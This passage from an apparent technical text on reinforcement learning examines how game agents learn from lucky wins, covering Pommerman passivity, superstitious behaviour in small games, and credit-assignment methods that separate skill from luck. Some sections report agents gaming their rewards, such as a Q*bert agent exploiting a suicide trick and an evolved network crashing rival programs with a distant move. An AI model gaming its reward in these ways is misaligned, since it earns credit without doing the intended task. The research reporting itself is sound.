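In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested A2C, a close relative of A3C, on versions of four of these games. They trained five agents on each level, each for five million frames.

| Game | Tempting choice | Better choice | What the trained agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins | Take a nearby path with a few coins | Take a farther path with more coins | Learned the better path on two small levels, but took the nearby one on the largest |
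| Flower | Pick flowers as soon as possible | Let each flower grow until it is worth 10 points | Picked them faster and faster, until their score fell |
| WaferThinMints | Eat every mint | Stop at nine, because the tenth kills the player and costs 20 points | Rushed to eat the first mints, and averaged -6.21 points |
| Invest | Keep the points already collected | Pay bankers, who return more later | Avoided all the bankers, then went back to the quickest one |

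DeceptiCoins is the simplest greed trap. Once the player enters a path, it can't go back for the other coins. An agent that starts next to the short path will probably take it while still moving at random, and each coin it collects there makes it more likely to take that path again. To discover the better path, it has to walk past a reward it has already learned to collect. On the largest level, the agents averaged 2 points, while the best look-ahead program averaged 4.

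In Flower, the agents' scores fell because they learned to reach the flowers more quickly. Early in training they were slow to find the flowers, which gave the flowers time to grow. As the agents learned an efficient circuit, they picked each flower while it was still worth little. They averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for the best look-ahead program.

Invest is the closest of the four to laying a bomb, because the player must accept an immediate loss to get a later gain. The green banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 steps, the red one takes 7 and returns 15 after 60, and the blue one takes 5 and returns 10 after 90. At first the agents bumped into all three by accident and scored fairly well. Then they learned to avoid the immediate penalties, and their scores dropped. They gave up the bankers in order of delay, starting with the longest: blue, red, then green.

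The agents later rediscovered the green banker, but they also learned to run to a far corner after paying and wait there, although standing next to the banker would have let them invest again sooner. The run took about as long as the banker took to return, so the reward tended to arrive when the agent reached the corner. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments with pigeons, which received food at regular intervals whatever they did and developed elaborate rituals, as if these produced the food.

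The agents in Invest could recover because a banker pays the player back no matter what the player does next, so one accidental investment is enough to produce the gain. A Pommerman agent that lays a bomb by accident must escape it, lay several more and then catch an opponent before it receives any reward.

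## What does an agent learn when its opponent destroys itself?

An agent that has stopped laying bombs can still win, because its opponent may blow itself up. If these false positive wins are equally likely whatever the agent does, they only add noise. But if the agent gets more of them by staying out of danger, training on more games only makes it more passive.

### Lucky wins as noise

Suppose wood still closes off the agent's corner, and the agent chooses between walking left and walking right. Neither choice affects who survives. The opponent blows itself up in half of all games, and the rest are ties, which the simulator scores as -1. The expected return is 0, so a win gives an advantage of +1 and a tie gives -1. For each direction, updates that raise its probability are as common on average as updates that lower it, so over many games the agent correctly learns no preference.

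Lucky wins don't reverse the agent's preferences when its moves do matter, either. Let $q$ be the probability that the opponent destroys itself if nobody kills it first, and let $r(a)$ be the expected return after action $a$ in the games where it would not destroy itself. If the agent is certain to survive, it wins all the other games whatever it does. Its expected return, ignoring the discount, is then

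$$R(a) = q + (1-q)\,r(a)$$

The difference in value between two actions is $1-q$ times what it would be if the opponent never destroyed itself. This makes the difference smaller but doesn't change which action is better.

An agent can learn much more slowly when its opponent often destroys itself. Suppose the agent never dies from its own bombs and its attack kills the opponent 10% of the time. Against an opponent that never destroys itself, attacking wins 10% of games and waiting wins none. The agent needs about 36 games of attacking and 36 of waiting to bring the standard error down to half the difference in win rates. Against an opponent that destroys itself half the time, attacking wins 55% of games and waiting wins 50%. The difference is halved because half of the opponents that the attack kills would have died anyway. The results also vary more, since a waiting agent wins some games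 and ties others, so the agent needs about 800 games of each kind, or 22 times as many.

Noise can also do lasting damage if the policy settles too early. A run of lucky wins may lead the agent to keep repeating some pointless move and rarely try anything else. A3C's bonus for unpredictable behaviour gives some protection against this.

*Learning to Play Imperfect-Information Games by Imitating an Oracle Planner* reduces this noise by ruling out moves that take players straight into flames. Hindsight baselines address it by accounting for luck that becomes visible only after the move.

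### When waiting beats fighting

The formula above assumes that the agent is still alive when its opponent destroys itself. Attacking puts that at risk, because the agent may blow itself up first. It then can't benefit from the opponent's mistakes, even if its own actions have no effect on them.

Suppose the agent chooses at the start of a game between waiting and making one attack. The attack kills the agent with probability $s = 0.4$ and the opponent with probability $k = 0.1$. Otherwise the attack changes nothing, and the agent waits. An opponent that survives the attack destroys itself with probability $q$, and if it doesn't, the game is a tie. The value of $s$ is the risk that Kartal and colleagues calculated for an agent that moves at random after laying a bomb in a typical starting corner. The other numbers are illustrative.

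With a win worth +1 and a loss or tie worth -1, the expected returns are

$$R_{\text{wait}} = q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

$$R_{\text{attack}} = k - s + (1-k-s)(2q-1) = q - 0.8$$

Attacking is better only if $q - 0.8$ is greater than $2q - 1$, which means that $q$ must be below 0.2. For other values of $k$ and $s$, the threshold is

$$q < \frac{k}{k+s}$$

| Opponent destroys itself ($q$) | Return from waiting | Return from attacking | Attacker's win rate | False positives among those wins |
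|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1.0 | -0.8 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1 | -0.8 | -0.7 | 15% | 33% |
| 0.2 | -0.6 | -0.6 | 20% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | -0.3 | 35% | 71% |
| 0.8 | +0.6 | 0.0 | 50% | 80% |

The threshold is also the agent's chance of winning a fight to the death. Each attack is four times as likely to kill the agent as to kill the opponent, so if the agent kept attacking until one player was dead, and the opponent made no mistakes, the agent would win one fight in five. The agent should attack only if it is more likely to win such a fight than the opponent is to destroy itself.

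When waiting can only produce ties, scoring them as -1 gives a passive agent a reason to attack. A careless opponent can remove that reason, since waiting now produces wins. At $q = 0.5$, an agent that chooses each option half the time has an average return of -0.15. Waiting has an advantage of +0.15 and attacking has one of -0.15. Playing more games makes these estimates more accurate and the agent more reliably passive.

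An agent becomes passive when its opponent is careless and attacking is dangerous to the agent itself. The proportion of false positive wins doesn't show by itself whether this will happen. The expert agent that never dies from its own bombs wins 55% of its games against an opponent with $q = 0.5$, and 82% of those wins are false positives. That proportion is higher than for the clumsy attacker in the table, yet the expert still does better by attacking.

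The threshold rises quickly as the agent becomes more skilled. If the agent cuts its risk of dying from 0.4 to 0.1, and its attack is no more deadly than before, attacking is worthwhile against any opponent that destroys itself in less than half of games. At a risk of 0.02, the threshold is $q = 0.83$. But the agent has to practise with bombs to reduce its risk, and the rewards discourage it from practising while the risk is still high.

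### How the scoring of ties matters

If a tie scores 0, waiting earns $q$ and attacking earns $0.5q - 0.3$. Attacking is then worse against every opponent, including one that never makes a mistake. The condition for attacking becomes

$$q < \frac{k-s}{k+s}$$

so the agent must be more likely to kill its opponent than itself before any attack is worthwhile. Against an opponent that destroys itself half the time, it must be three times as likely.

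Gao and colleagues scored draws as 0 when they trained Skynet, their entry in the 2018 team competition. Their opponents at that stage laid no bombs, so waiting could never produce a win. Even so, the agent won fewer than 20% of its games and drew nearly all the rest. The researchers attribute the slow learning partly to these unrewarded draws. They also gave small rewards for visiting new squares and picking up power-ups, and 0.5 for each enemy's death, so the two-option example doesn't fully describe the rewards their agent learned from.

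The competition rules also discourage endless hiding. Resnick and colleagues explain that the organisers replay a tied game, and if it ties again, they replay it on a board that shrinks until there is a winner. As the board shrinks, passages at the border suddenly turn into walls and kill anyone standing there. This reduces ties but still rewards waiting, because a careful agent can retreat towards the middle and outlive a careless one. Skynet's designers trained it only on the ordinary board, although the competition used the shrinking one.

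### What the example leaves out

The example favors the attacker because it starts with the opponent within reach. In the full game, an agent that needs eight such bombs to clear a path survives all eight only 1.7% of the time. Even if it always won after surviving them, waiting would be better against any opponent that destroyed itself more than 1.7% of the time.

In other ways, the example favors the waiting agent. Real opponents hunt down agents that hide, and a hiding agent that hasn't cleared any wood has few ways to escape. Discounting also makes late wins worth less, although with a discount factor of 0.999, a win at step 700 keeps about half its value. In the full game's free-for-all, waiting wins only if all three rivals die, but they can kill one another as well as themselves.

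The example also treats $q$ as a fixed property of the opponent, although an agent can sometimes raise it. Gao and colleagues report that a network that never lays bombs can learn to beat SimpleAgent, the simulator's rule-based player, by standing diagonally next to it so that SimpleAgent gets stuck on its own bomb. This network isn't passive and has learned something about its opponent, but they found that its policy doesn't work against other types of opponents. Researchers have also trained adversaries specifically to provoke failures of this kind.

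### Is passive play a mistake?

Against an opponent with $q = 0.5$, a waiting agent has chosen the better of its two options, so the reward hasn't misled it about how to beat that opponent. Whether the reward is deceptive in the wider sense, of drawing learning away from the best policy, depends on which opponents the agent must eventually beat. Waiting is good play if the agent will only ever meet this opponent and can't become safer with bombs. If it will also meet careful opponents, it needs another policy, because at $q = 0$ a waiting agent never wins, while even the clumsy attacker wins 10% of its games.

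This also makes the win rate a poor measure of progress. Suppose an agent starts as the clumsy attacker and gradually gives up attacking against an opponent with $q = 0.5$. Its win rate rises from 35% to 50%, even though its earned wins fall from 10% of games to none.

Counting enemy deaths has the same weakness. Huynh and colleagues used the average number of enemy deaths to measure their agent's performance and to decide how quickly to withdraw the extra rewards for exploring. In the first two stages of training, the enemies laid no bombs and so could not destroy themselves. In the third, they laid bombs at random, so the count could include deaths the agent had no part in.

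### Passive agents in Pommerman

The agent that Meisheri and colleagues named "Cautious" gives the best estimate of how often waiting wins in practice. It laid no bombs, yet won 14.9% of its team games against the copies of SimpleAgent it had started from. Those copies had lost 15.6% of their games against motionless opponents, always because of their own bombs. The two rates are close, which suggests that Cautious won mostly because the copies killed themselves, as they would have against any opponent that stayed alive. The similarity may be partly luck, since the copies behave differently when an opponent moves.

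With the safety filter, the copies lost only 0.9% of their games against motionless opponents, which suggests that a waiting agent would beat them in about 1% of games. A small change to an opponent can therefore remove most of the reward for passive play.

Some researchers deliberately build passive play into a program. *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021) trained agents with rule-based advisers that suggest moves. One adviser has rules only for avoiding danger and collecting power-ups, and relies on the opponent to make a mistake. The paper calls this "a very effective strategy" in Pommerman, but ranks the adviser below another whose rules cover the whole game, including laying bombs. This ranking fits the example, where waiting is better than attacking badly but worse than attacking well.

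Search doesn't necessarily prevent passivity. In *Know your Enemy*, Weil, Meuser and colleagues (2023) combined a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search and trained it in the free-for-all game against three rule-based opponents. Wins scored 1, draws 0 and losses -1, with no discounting or extra rewards. In one version, the search considered only the agent's own moves and used a model to predict the other players' moves. The network first learned to copy a million recorded decisions by rule-based players. This agent then became more passive during further training.

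The scoring in that experiment favours waiting, and the search could also predict that waiting would improve the agent's result. It modelled the opponents with the same rule-based program that controlled them, though with different random choices, so its simulations would include their typical mistakes. Weil and colleagues note that an agent can exploit its opponents better when the model is closer to their real behaviour. But this doesn't prove that self-destruction caused the passivity, because an agent facing three armed rivals has good reason to keep its distance even if none of them ever dies from its own bomb.

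*Automated Gaming Pommerman* (2019) describes a DQN agent that learned that bombs were dangerous, stopped laying them, and hid in a corner to wait for the others to eliminate themselves. DQN estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest value. The description rests on about five games against three SimpleAgents, and the agent scored -1 in all of them. Five games are far too few for a network to learn such a strategy from scratch. An agent that has learned nothing yet may also stand in a corner and look as if it is waiting for its opponents to fail.

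In team games, an agent can receive an unearned win even if both opponents play without a mistake. Gao and colleagues describe a game in which one agent kills both opponents while its partner camps. Both teammates receive the winning reward, which reinforces what they call a "lazy" agent. They also describe an agent that kills one opponent and then blows itself up before its partner finishes the game. The shared win rewards the self-destruction along with the kill. To reduce this effect, they gave an agent that died on a winning team a final reward of only 0.5.

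These wins create the same choice between waiting and fighting. For a camping agent, a strong partner has the same effect as a careless opponent, because the agent often wins without taking any risk. Unlike in the two-player case, the reward for camping grows as the partner improves, and the partner is often a copy of the agent. If both copies start to camp, neither can rely on the other for wins.

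### Training against an opponent that cannot destroy itself

If false positive wins are harmful, an agent should learn more easily without them. In the paper on terminal prediction, Kartal and colleagues trained agents on the small two-player board against two opponents. One never moved or laid a bomb, so the agent earned every win against it. The other was the simulator's rule-based player, which could destroy itself.

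Plain A3C needed almost a million games to settle on a good policy against the motionless opponent, so learning can be very slow even without false positive wins.

Training against the rule-based opponent took three days on 24 processor cores, compared with six hours for the motionless opponent. The researchers suggest that the extra time was "possibly due to episodes with false positive rewards". They repeated each experiment three times from different random starting points.

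The comparison can't confirm this, because the two opponents differ in many other ways:

- The rule-based player lays bombs near its opponent, so it can kill the learner. The motionless one can't.
- It dodges explosions, which makes it harder to kill.
- It collects power-ups, and its behaviour changes with the ones it has found, so the learner has more situations to master.
- It runs a path-finding algorithm at every step, so each game takes longer to compute. Three days of training therefore contain fewer than 12 times as many steps as six hours.

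The motionless opponent is harder to beat in one respect, because the learner has to go all the way to it, while the rule-based player moves around the board and may come to the learner. Results from another of the group's papers suggest that this matters. The tree-search player that Kartal and colleagues tested won 88 of 200 games against the motionless opponent. Its average reward of -0.23 against the rule-based player works out at 77 wins in 200, assuming that ties scored -1. That is only 11 fewer wins, even though the rule-based player moved, dodged and fought back.

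False positives could explain that small difference, if the rule-based player lost games by killing itself. Its habit of approaching its enemies could also explain it, since the search player wouldn't have to cross the board to reach it. The average reward doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show how the plain A3C agent won its games against the rule-based player, only that it won slightly more than a third of them, for an average of -0.27.

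Training time is better at revealing noise than passivity. If wins from an opponent's self-destruction only add noise, the agent needs more games to learn to fight. But if those wins reward waiting, the agent may settle quickly on hiding, which is easier to learn than fighting, and its training curve will flatten early at a respectable level. To detect this passivity, a researcher would have to count the bombs the agent lays and the wins that come from them.

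A cleaner experiment would train two groups of agents against the same rule-based opponent, but exclude the games in which that opponent killed itself from one group's updates. Both groups would face the same dangers, and their games would take equally long to compute. If the group trained without the lucky wins needed fewer games to learn to earn wins, then training on the lucky wins probably slowed the other group.

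### When the agent causes the failure

In the examples so far, the agent mostly did nothing to cause the opponent's death. In some games, agents have learned to make an opponent fail by means the designers never intended. The reward then follows from the agent's own actions, but it still doesn't teach the intended skill.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play Atari games, including Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a platform and tries to complete levels. One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned it enough points for an extra life, and it repeated this over and over.

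*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, instead attributes the same behaviour to a known bug in the game, which means that the jump doesn't count as a lost life. Under either explanation, the agent could keep jumping without running out of lives, and each jump earned points.

The problem isn't specific to policy gradients, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues used an evolution strategy. In each round, 798 slightly altered copies of a network played the game, and the algorithm combined the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network. It used only each copy's total score and did not credit individual moves. The researchers also let each training game continue after the agent lost a life, so it could learn strategies that span several lives. If they had ended the game at the first death, the agent could have used the trick only once per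 game.

The second case comes from the collection of anecdotes. In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One student submitted an evolved neural network whose move encoding allowed enormous coordinates. Through evolution, the network came to open with a move extremely far away, which won it many games. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited.

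The distant move had no strategic value, because a single mark far from all the others creates no threat, but it was excellent under the tournament's rules and caused the wins. Crediting moves more accurately therefore wouldn't have helped, because a method that identified the exact move responsible for each win would have reinforced the distant move even faster.

The same is true of the trick in Q\*bert, where luring the enemy over the edge does earn the points. It isn't true of a Pommerman agent that wins while wandering around its corner, since its moves had no effect on the opponent and accurate credit assignment would neither reinforce nor discourage them. Passive play is an intermediate case, because staying alive helped the agent win, so even a perfectly accurate method would give it some credit for avoiding danger.

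## Can a learning method tell an earned win from a lucky one?

A Pommerman agent can win by wandering around its corner while its opponent blows itself up. Anyone watching can see that the agent didn't earn the win, but the learning algorithm receives only the +1 reward. Several methods try to estimate how much of a result came from the agent's own moves. They can remove much of the noise that lucky wins add, but they don't make an agent fight if waiting wins more often.

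### Dividing a result into skill and luck

Pan and Schölkopf start with a lottery in which two people pick their favourite numbers and one of them wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, but every choice had the same expected prize, so picking those numbers had an advantage of zero and the win was luck.

To extend this idea to a whole game, suppose first that only the agent's choices are random. An action from a given state then always leads to the same next state, so with accurate values its advantage equals the temporal-difference error, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$.

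Now add up the advantages of all the agent's moves, with the usual discounting. The value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Only the rewards and the value of the starting state remain:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t) = G - V(s_0)$$

Here $G$ is the return of the whole game. It equals the return the agent could expect at the start, plus the effects of its actions.

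In a game with chance, the same action can lead to different next states, and its advantage depends on their average value. The state that actually follows is usually better or worse than that average, so the sum no longer matches the return. Pan and Schölkopf treat whatever picks the next state as a second player, "nature", with a fixed policy of its own. Nature's advantage at each step is the missing term:

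$$B_t = V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s') \mid s_t, a_t\right]$$

$$G = V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t \left(A_t + \gamma B_t\right)$$

The $A$ terms measure skill and the $B$ terms measure luck.

Nature can include an opponent if the opponent's policy doesn't change. In Pommerman, the next state depends on the agent's move and the opponent's simultaneous move, so an opponent's decision to trap itself beside its own bomb counts as luck. If the agent made that mistake more likely, the increase counts as skill. The table gives examples against an opponent that destroys itself in half of all games if left alone. A tie scores -1, and there is no discounting.

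| What happens | Expected return | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wanders in a sealed corner, and the opponent blows itself up | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| The agent wanders in a sealed corner, and the game is a tie | 0 | 0 | -1 | -1 |
| The agent blocks the opponent's escape, which raises its risk of death to 80%, and it dies | 0 | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1 |
| The agent blocks the opponent's escape, but it survives and the game is a tie | 0 | +0.6 | -1.6 | -1 |

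In the third game, the decomposition credits the agent for blocking the escape, even though the bomb was the opponent's. It gives the same credit in the fourth game, where the block failed.

A3C's temporal-difference error is the sum of the two terms, $A_t + \gamma B_t$. Even with perfect value estimates, A3C therefore credits the agent's current move for the opponent's blunder. When the opponent traps itself, the value of the position jumps, and whatever move the agent made at that step becomes more probable.

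Pan and Schölkopf's algorithm separates the terms by fitting $V$, $A$ and $B$ to recorded games so that they add up to the returns. It also requires the skill term $A$ to average zero over the policy's actions, and the luck term $B$ to average zero over the possible next states. Without the requirement on $B$, the algorithm could attribute any result to luck. But enforcing it requires the probability of each next state, which the algorithm usually has to learn from experience.

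The first tests of the luck term used simplified versions of five Atari games. The term made no difference in the games without randomness, but in the others, agents with it scored higher than agents without it.

Learning the probabilities took too much computation in games with detailed images, because the algorithm had to predict the next screen. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) reduced the computation by using a model that predicts a compressed summary of the screen and allows only a small number of possible outcomes at each step. Eight outcomes worked about as well as sixteen. Their agents, trained on 47 full Atari games for 20 million frames each, roughly matched the scores that Rainbow DQN, a standard algorithm, reached in 200 million frames. When they removed the luck term, the combined score fell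 from 2.79 to 1.75.

That drop doesn't measure how much lucky results slow learning, because the luck term also corrects for learning from old games played under earlier policies. The Atari games are deterministic, so the randomness came from what the agent couldn't see and from a test setting that sometimes repeats the agent's previous action. The researchers also left out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where finding any reward is the main difficulty.

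The 2026 version extends the decomposition to agents that see only part of the game, as in team Pommerman, by replacing the state with everything the agent has observed so far. If an agent walks around a corner and finds a live bomb it could not have expected, the fall in its expected return counts as bad luck.

### Baselines that use hindsight

Mesnard and colleagues separate luck from skill by changing the baseline. In their football example, Alice's moves got an advantage of +1 because she couldn't know before the game how good her teammate Megan was, but she knows afterwards. A team with Megan usually wins, so a baseline that takes Megan's skill into account is close to +1. The advantage of Alice's moves is then close to 0.

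In general, the method replaces the value of the state with an expected return that also depends on some information from later in the game, written $\Phi_t$:

$$\hat{A}_t = G_t - V(s_t, \Phi_t)$$

Baselines normally exclude later information because it may depend on the action being evaluated. Mesnard and colleagues prove that a baseline can use later information that is independent of the action, given the state, without changing the average policy-gradient update. The variance of the advantage estimate is then the same or lower.

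The average update stays the same. The information doesn't change how likely each action was, so the baseline's effects on the updates for different actions cancel out on average. The variance can't rise because an accurate prediction that uses more information is, on average, at least as close to the actual return.

With the ordinary baseline, the choice between left and right by the agent in the sealed corner gets an advantage of +1 after a win and -1 after a tie. A baseline that accounts for whether the opponent destroyed itself is +1 in the games where it did and -1 in the others. The advantage is then always 0, which is correct because the two directions are equally good.

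The saving matters more when the agent has something to learn. The expert that never dies from its own bombs needed about 800 games of attacking and 800 of waiting to tell which was better. If the baseline includes whether the opponent would have destroyed itself if left alone, the same calculation gives about 74 games of each. The opponent would have destroyed itself in half the games, and the expert wins those whatever it does, so their advantage is 0 and they add no noise. The agent still needs roughly twice the 36 games it needs against an opponent that never destroys itself, because only half the games contain any information about the choice.

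### When hindsight removes real skill

This calculation relies on a fact that nobody can observe. If the expert kills the opponent at step 100, no one finds out whether the opponent would have blown itself up at step 300. A program can observe whether the opponent did blow itself up, but that depends on the agent's action, because the agent may kill the opponent first.

Using the observed event instead biases the update. Suppose the agent attacks in half its games and waits in the rest. The expert's attack is worth 0.10 more than waiting, but the biased baseline makes it look 0.19 better because it gives the attack full credit for every kill, even though half of those opponents would have died anyway.

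For the clumsy attacker, whose attacks kill it 40% of the time, attacking is worth 0.30 less than waiting, but the bias from including the observed event in the baseline makes it look 0.16 better. The agent would then win fewer games against this opponent, though a designer who wants an agent that fights might welcome the bias. The same kind of error can also hide an agent's skill.

Suppose the agent can block its opponent's escape, which raises the opponent's risk of dying from 50% to 80%. If the baseline includes the opponent's death, it is +1 when the opponent dies and -1 when it survives, so the advantage is 0 in every game and the agent never learns that blocking works. Mesnard and colleagues describe the extreme case as "learned helplessness", in which the agent behaves as if chance decided everything and all actions were equivalent.

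Whether information is safe depends on which move the algorithm is judging. Pommerman players move simultaneously, so an opponent's decision to lay a bomb at step 300 can't depend on the agent's move at that step. But it can depend on the agent's move at step 290, which may have driven the opponent into a dead end. Information about the opponent's identity, the closest match to Megan's skill, is safe for every move if the program picks the opponent at random before the game from a pool of careful and careless players.

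DeepMind used safe information of this kind when it trained its StarCraft II program. The baseline included what the opponent could see at that moment, although the agent couldn't see it.

When nobody can supply such information by hand, Mesnard and colleagues train a network to find it. The network takes the whole game as input and produces a summary that helps predict the return. A second network predicts the agent's action from the summary. If its predictions improve on the policy's own probabilities, the summary must contain information about the action, and training penalises the first network for including it.

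They tested this on a version of the game with the key and the door. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collects ten apples in the second, and earns 1 point in the third if it has the key to open the door. In each episode, the apples are worth either 1 point each or 10 points each. An agent that collects all the apples but ignores the key earns 55 points on average, so the ordinary baseline produces these advantages:

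| Choice | Apples worth 10 | Apples worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the key and open the door | +46 | -44 |
| Leave the key | +45 | -45 |

If the baseline includes the value of the apples, taking the key scores +1 and leaving it scores 0, whatever the apples are worth. Like an opponent's self-destruction, the apples change the result far more than the agent's choice does. An ordinary actor-critic agent took around 3 billion steps to learn to open the door 80% of the time. Mesnard and colleagues' agent learned to do so much faster.

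The method did less well when luck had little effect on the reward. In a simpler task, the agent had to match a number it was shown, and the researchers added noise to the reward. With a lot of noise, the hindsight baseline was far better than the ordinary one. With almost none, it was worse, because the summary still contained a little information about the agent's choice, so the algorithm attributed to chance some of the reward that the choice had caused. In a version where the noise came from other learning agents, the method sped up learning, but the agents never reached the best policy. A learned hindsight baseline might therefore help a Pommerman agent against a careless opponent but hurt it against a careful one.

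### Working backwards from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares how often the agent took an action in games with a given outcome to how often it took that action in all games. Suppose the clumsy attacker waits in half its games, and wins 50% of those but only 35% of the games in which it attacks. It then waited in 59% of the games it won, compared with 50% of all games. The ratio is 1.18, so waiting gets extra credit for wins. In the sealed corner, left and right are equally common among the wins, so the ratio is 1 and neither move gets extra credit.

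The method can also credit actions that the agent didn't take in a given game, because the ratio exists for every action. But the agent has to learn the ratios, and they change whenever its policy changes. Schubert (2022), in *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, tested the method on small games, including a simplified version of Pong. Agents using exact ratios could do significantly better than those using the standard method on every task, but it was hard to keep learned ratios accurate as the policy changed.

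A ratio can also reflect luck if the method uses the wrong outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that the outcome alone doesn't show whether an action contributed to it. For example, a method that uses only the final state may be unable to distinguish a position the agent reached by skill from the same position reached by chance.

### Replaying the game with different moves

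A more direct way to find out whether a move mattered is to change it and replay the game. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) replace some of the agent's moves in a recorded game, replay it in a simulator, and measure how much the result changes. They keep the same chance events where possible, so that luck affects both games equally.

Changing one move at a time isn't enough to divide the credit, because moves often work only in combination. The researchers use a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If $f(Z)$ is the drop in the result when the replay replaces a set of moves $Z$, the credit for move $t$ in a game of $T$ moves is

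$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \,\not\ni\, t} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\bigl[f(Z \cup \{t\}) - f(Z)\bigr]$$

The credit for move $t$ is the extra drop in the result when that move is replaced, averaged over all the orders in which the moves could be replaced. Suppose a win worth 1 requires the agent to lay a bomb and then step out of the blast, and the replacements never do either. Replacing the bomb move first lowers the result from 1 to 0, but replacing it after the escape changes nothing because the win is already lost. Averaged over all orders, each of the two moves gets a credit of one half. A move that never affects the result gets exactly zero.

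An 800-move game has $2^{800}$ possible sets of moves, so the algorithm samples a few. Each replay contributes to the estimates for all the moves, and in some experiments one replay per game was enough. The replacement moves come from the agent's own policy, so a move's credit measures how much better it was than the agent's typical choice.

Li and colleagues designed a test called SkillLuck to check whether this helps an agent learn. The agent makes about 100 choices between two actions, but only two of them can matter:

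- The first choice selects a skill branch or a luck branch.
- On the skill branch, the last choice earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- On the luck branch, the agent gets a reward of about 1 half the time, whatever it does.

The best policy takes the skill branch and makes the correct final choice. The researchers compared their method with two standard policy-gradient algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, and eight versions of earlier credit assignment methods, including hindsight credit assignment and Mesnard and colleagues' hindsight baseline. They ran each method 50 times, for up to 3,000 episodes per run.

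Without added noise, several of the competing methods matched or beat the new one. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the rewards, the new method succeeded more often than all of them and needed at most a quarter as many episodes. The replay doubled the number of simulator steps per episode, so the new method used at most half as many steps in total.

In a related test, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The new method found the best policy in every run, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

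The third test presents a choice like the one facing an agent that is tempted to hide. At each step of a chain, the agent can continue without a reward or stop and take slightly less than half of the final prize. Every run started with one recorded success, so the agents only had to learn from a success, not find one. The rival methods had all failed by the time chains reached 15 steps, while the new method kept working on longer chains, though less reliably on the longest. It used 16 replays per episode in this test and lost its advantage in total simulator steps. On a long chain, replacing a random set of moves nearly always breaks the winning sequence, so most replays earn nothing and the estimates become noisy.

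These games are small enough for the agent to store a separate entry for every state. Li and colleagues leave Atari games and simulated robots to future work. Their method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The rival methods in these tests never used that ability, and counting simulator steps doesn't fully make up for the difference. Pommerman's simulator can return to earlier states, since tree-search players depend on it.

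The replay has a further problem in Pommerman. It reuses a recorded chance event only when the state and the agent's move are the same as in the original game, and otherwise draws a new one. In SkillLuck, the irrelevant moves don't change the state, so the replay quickly returns to its original course. In Pommerman, one different step changes the state by putting the agent on a different square. The replay would then draw the opponent's moves afresh, and an opponent that blew itself up in the original game would do so in only half the replays. After a lucky win, the replays would on average score 1 less than the original, and the formula would divide that difference as credit among moves that had no effect. Over many games, the credit for lucky wins and the blame for unlucky ties would cancel out, but they are the same noise that the method is meant to remove.

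A program could reduce the problem by reusing the opponent's random choices even after the agent's position has changed. This would work if the opponent ignores a distant agent, but less well if it reacts to the agent's every step. *Look Back* (2026) proposes replaying games in a learned model instead of a simulator, with each replay tied to what happened in the original game. The average update is then correct only if the model is exact, so the model would have to predict how the opponent responds to moves the agent never made.

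### Why accurate credit doesn't stop passive play

None of these experiments used Pommerman, but if waiting wins more games there than attacking, all three methods will favour waiting, because none of them changes which policy is best. Mesnard and colleagues prove that a valid hindsight baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Li and colleagues prove that their credits have the same best policy as the original rewards. Pan and Schölkopf's method estimates the same advantages as an ordinary critic, but more efficiently.

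Suppose, for example, that the clumsy attacker faces an opponent that destroys itself half the time. The agent attacks in half its games and waits in the rest, and a valid baseline takes into account whether the opponent would have destroyed itself if left alone.

| If left alone, the opponent would have | Baseline | Advantage of waiting | Average advantage of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroyed itself | +0.6 | +0.4 | -0.4 |
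| survived | -0.9 | -0.1 | +0.1 |
| Average of both cases | -0.15 | +0.15 | -0.15 |

Unlike the agent in the sealed corner, this agent gets positive credit for waiting in a game that its opponent lost through its own mistake. The credit is correct, because attacking could have killed the agent before that mistake. The averages in the last row are the same as with an ordinary baseline but less noisy, so the agent may become passive after fewer games.

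The same reasoning applies to agents that stop laying bombs. Suppose a draw scores 0 and a loss scores -1, the agent usually hides, and a single bomb has a 40% chance of killing it and no immediate benefit. The advantage of laying the bomb is then -0.4, and accurate credit assignment gives the bomb that value in every game. The moves that follow get -0.6 if the agent fails to escape and +0.4 if it survives. This teaches the agent how to flee much more clearly than the result alone would, which may help it become safe enough to attack. But it also teaches the agent not to lay the bomb, even in games it survives.

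SkillLuck doesn't test this problem, because its luck branch never has a higher average reward than its skill branch. A beginner that guesses the last choice on the skill branch earns 0.5 on average, the same as on the luck branch, and any improvement makes the skill branch better. If the luck branch gave a reward 80% of the time, the skill branch would still be best for an expert. But a beginner would do better on the luck branch until it got the last choice right more than 80% of the time, and it could practise that choice only on the skill branch.

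## Can the final reward be spread over the moves that led to it?

Reward redistribution shifts parts of a game's final reward to earlier steps, ideally to the moves that decided the game, while keeping the total the same. If an agent traps its opponent at step 290, the agent would receive much of its reward at that step, even though the opponent dies later.

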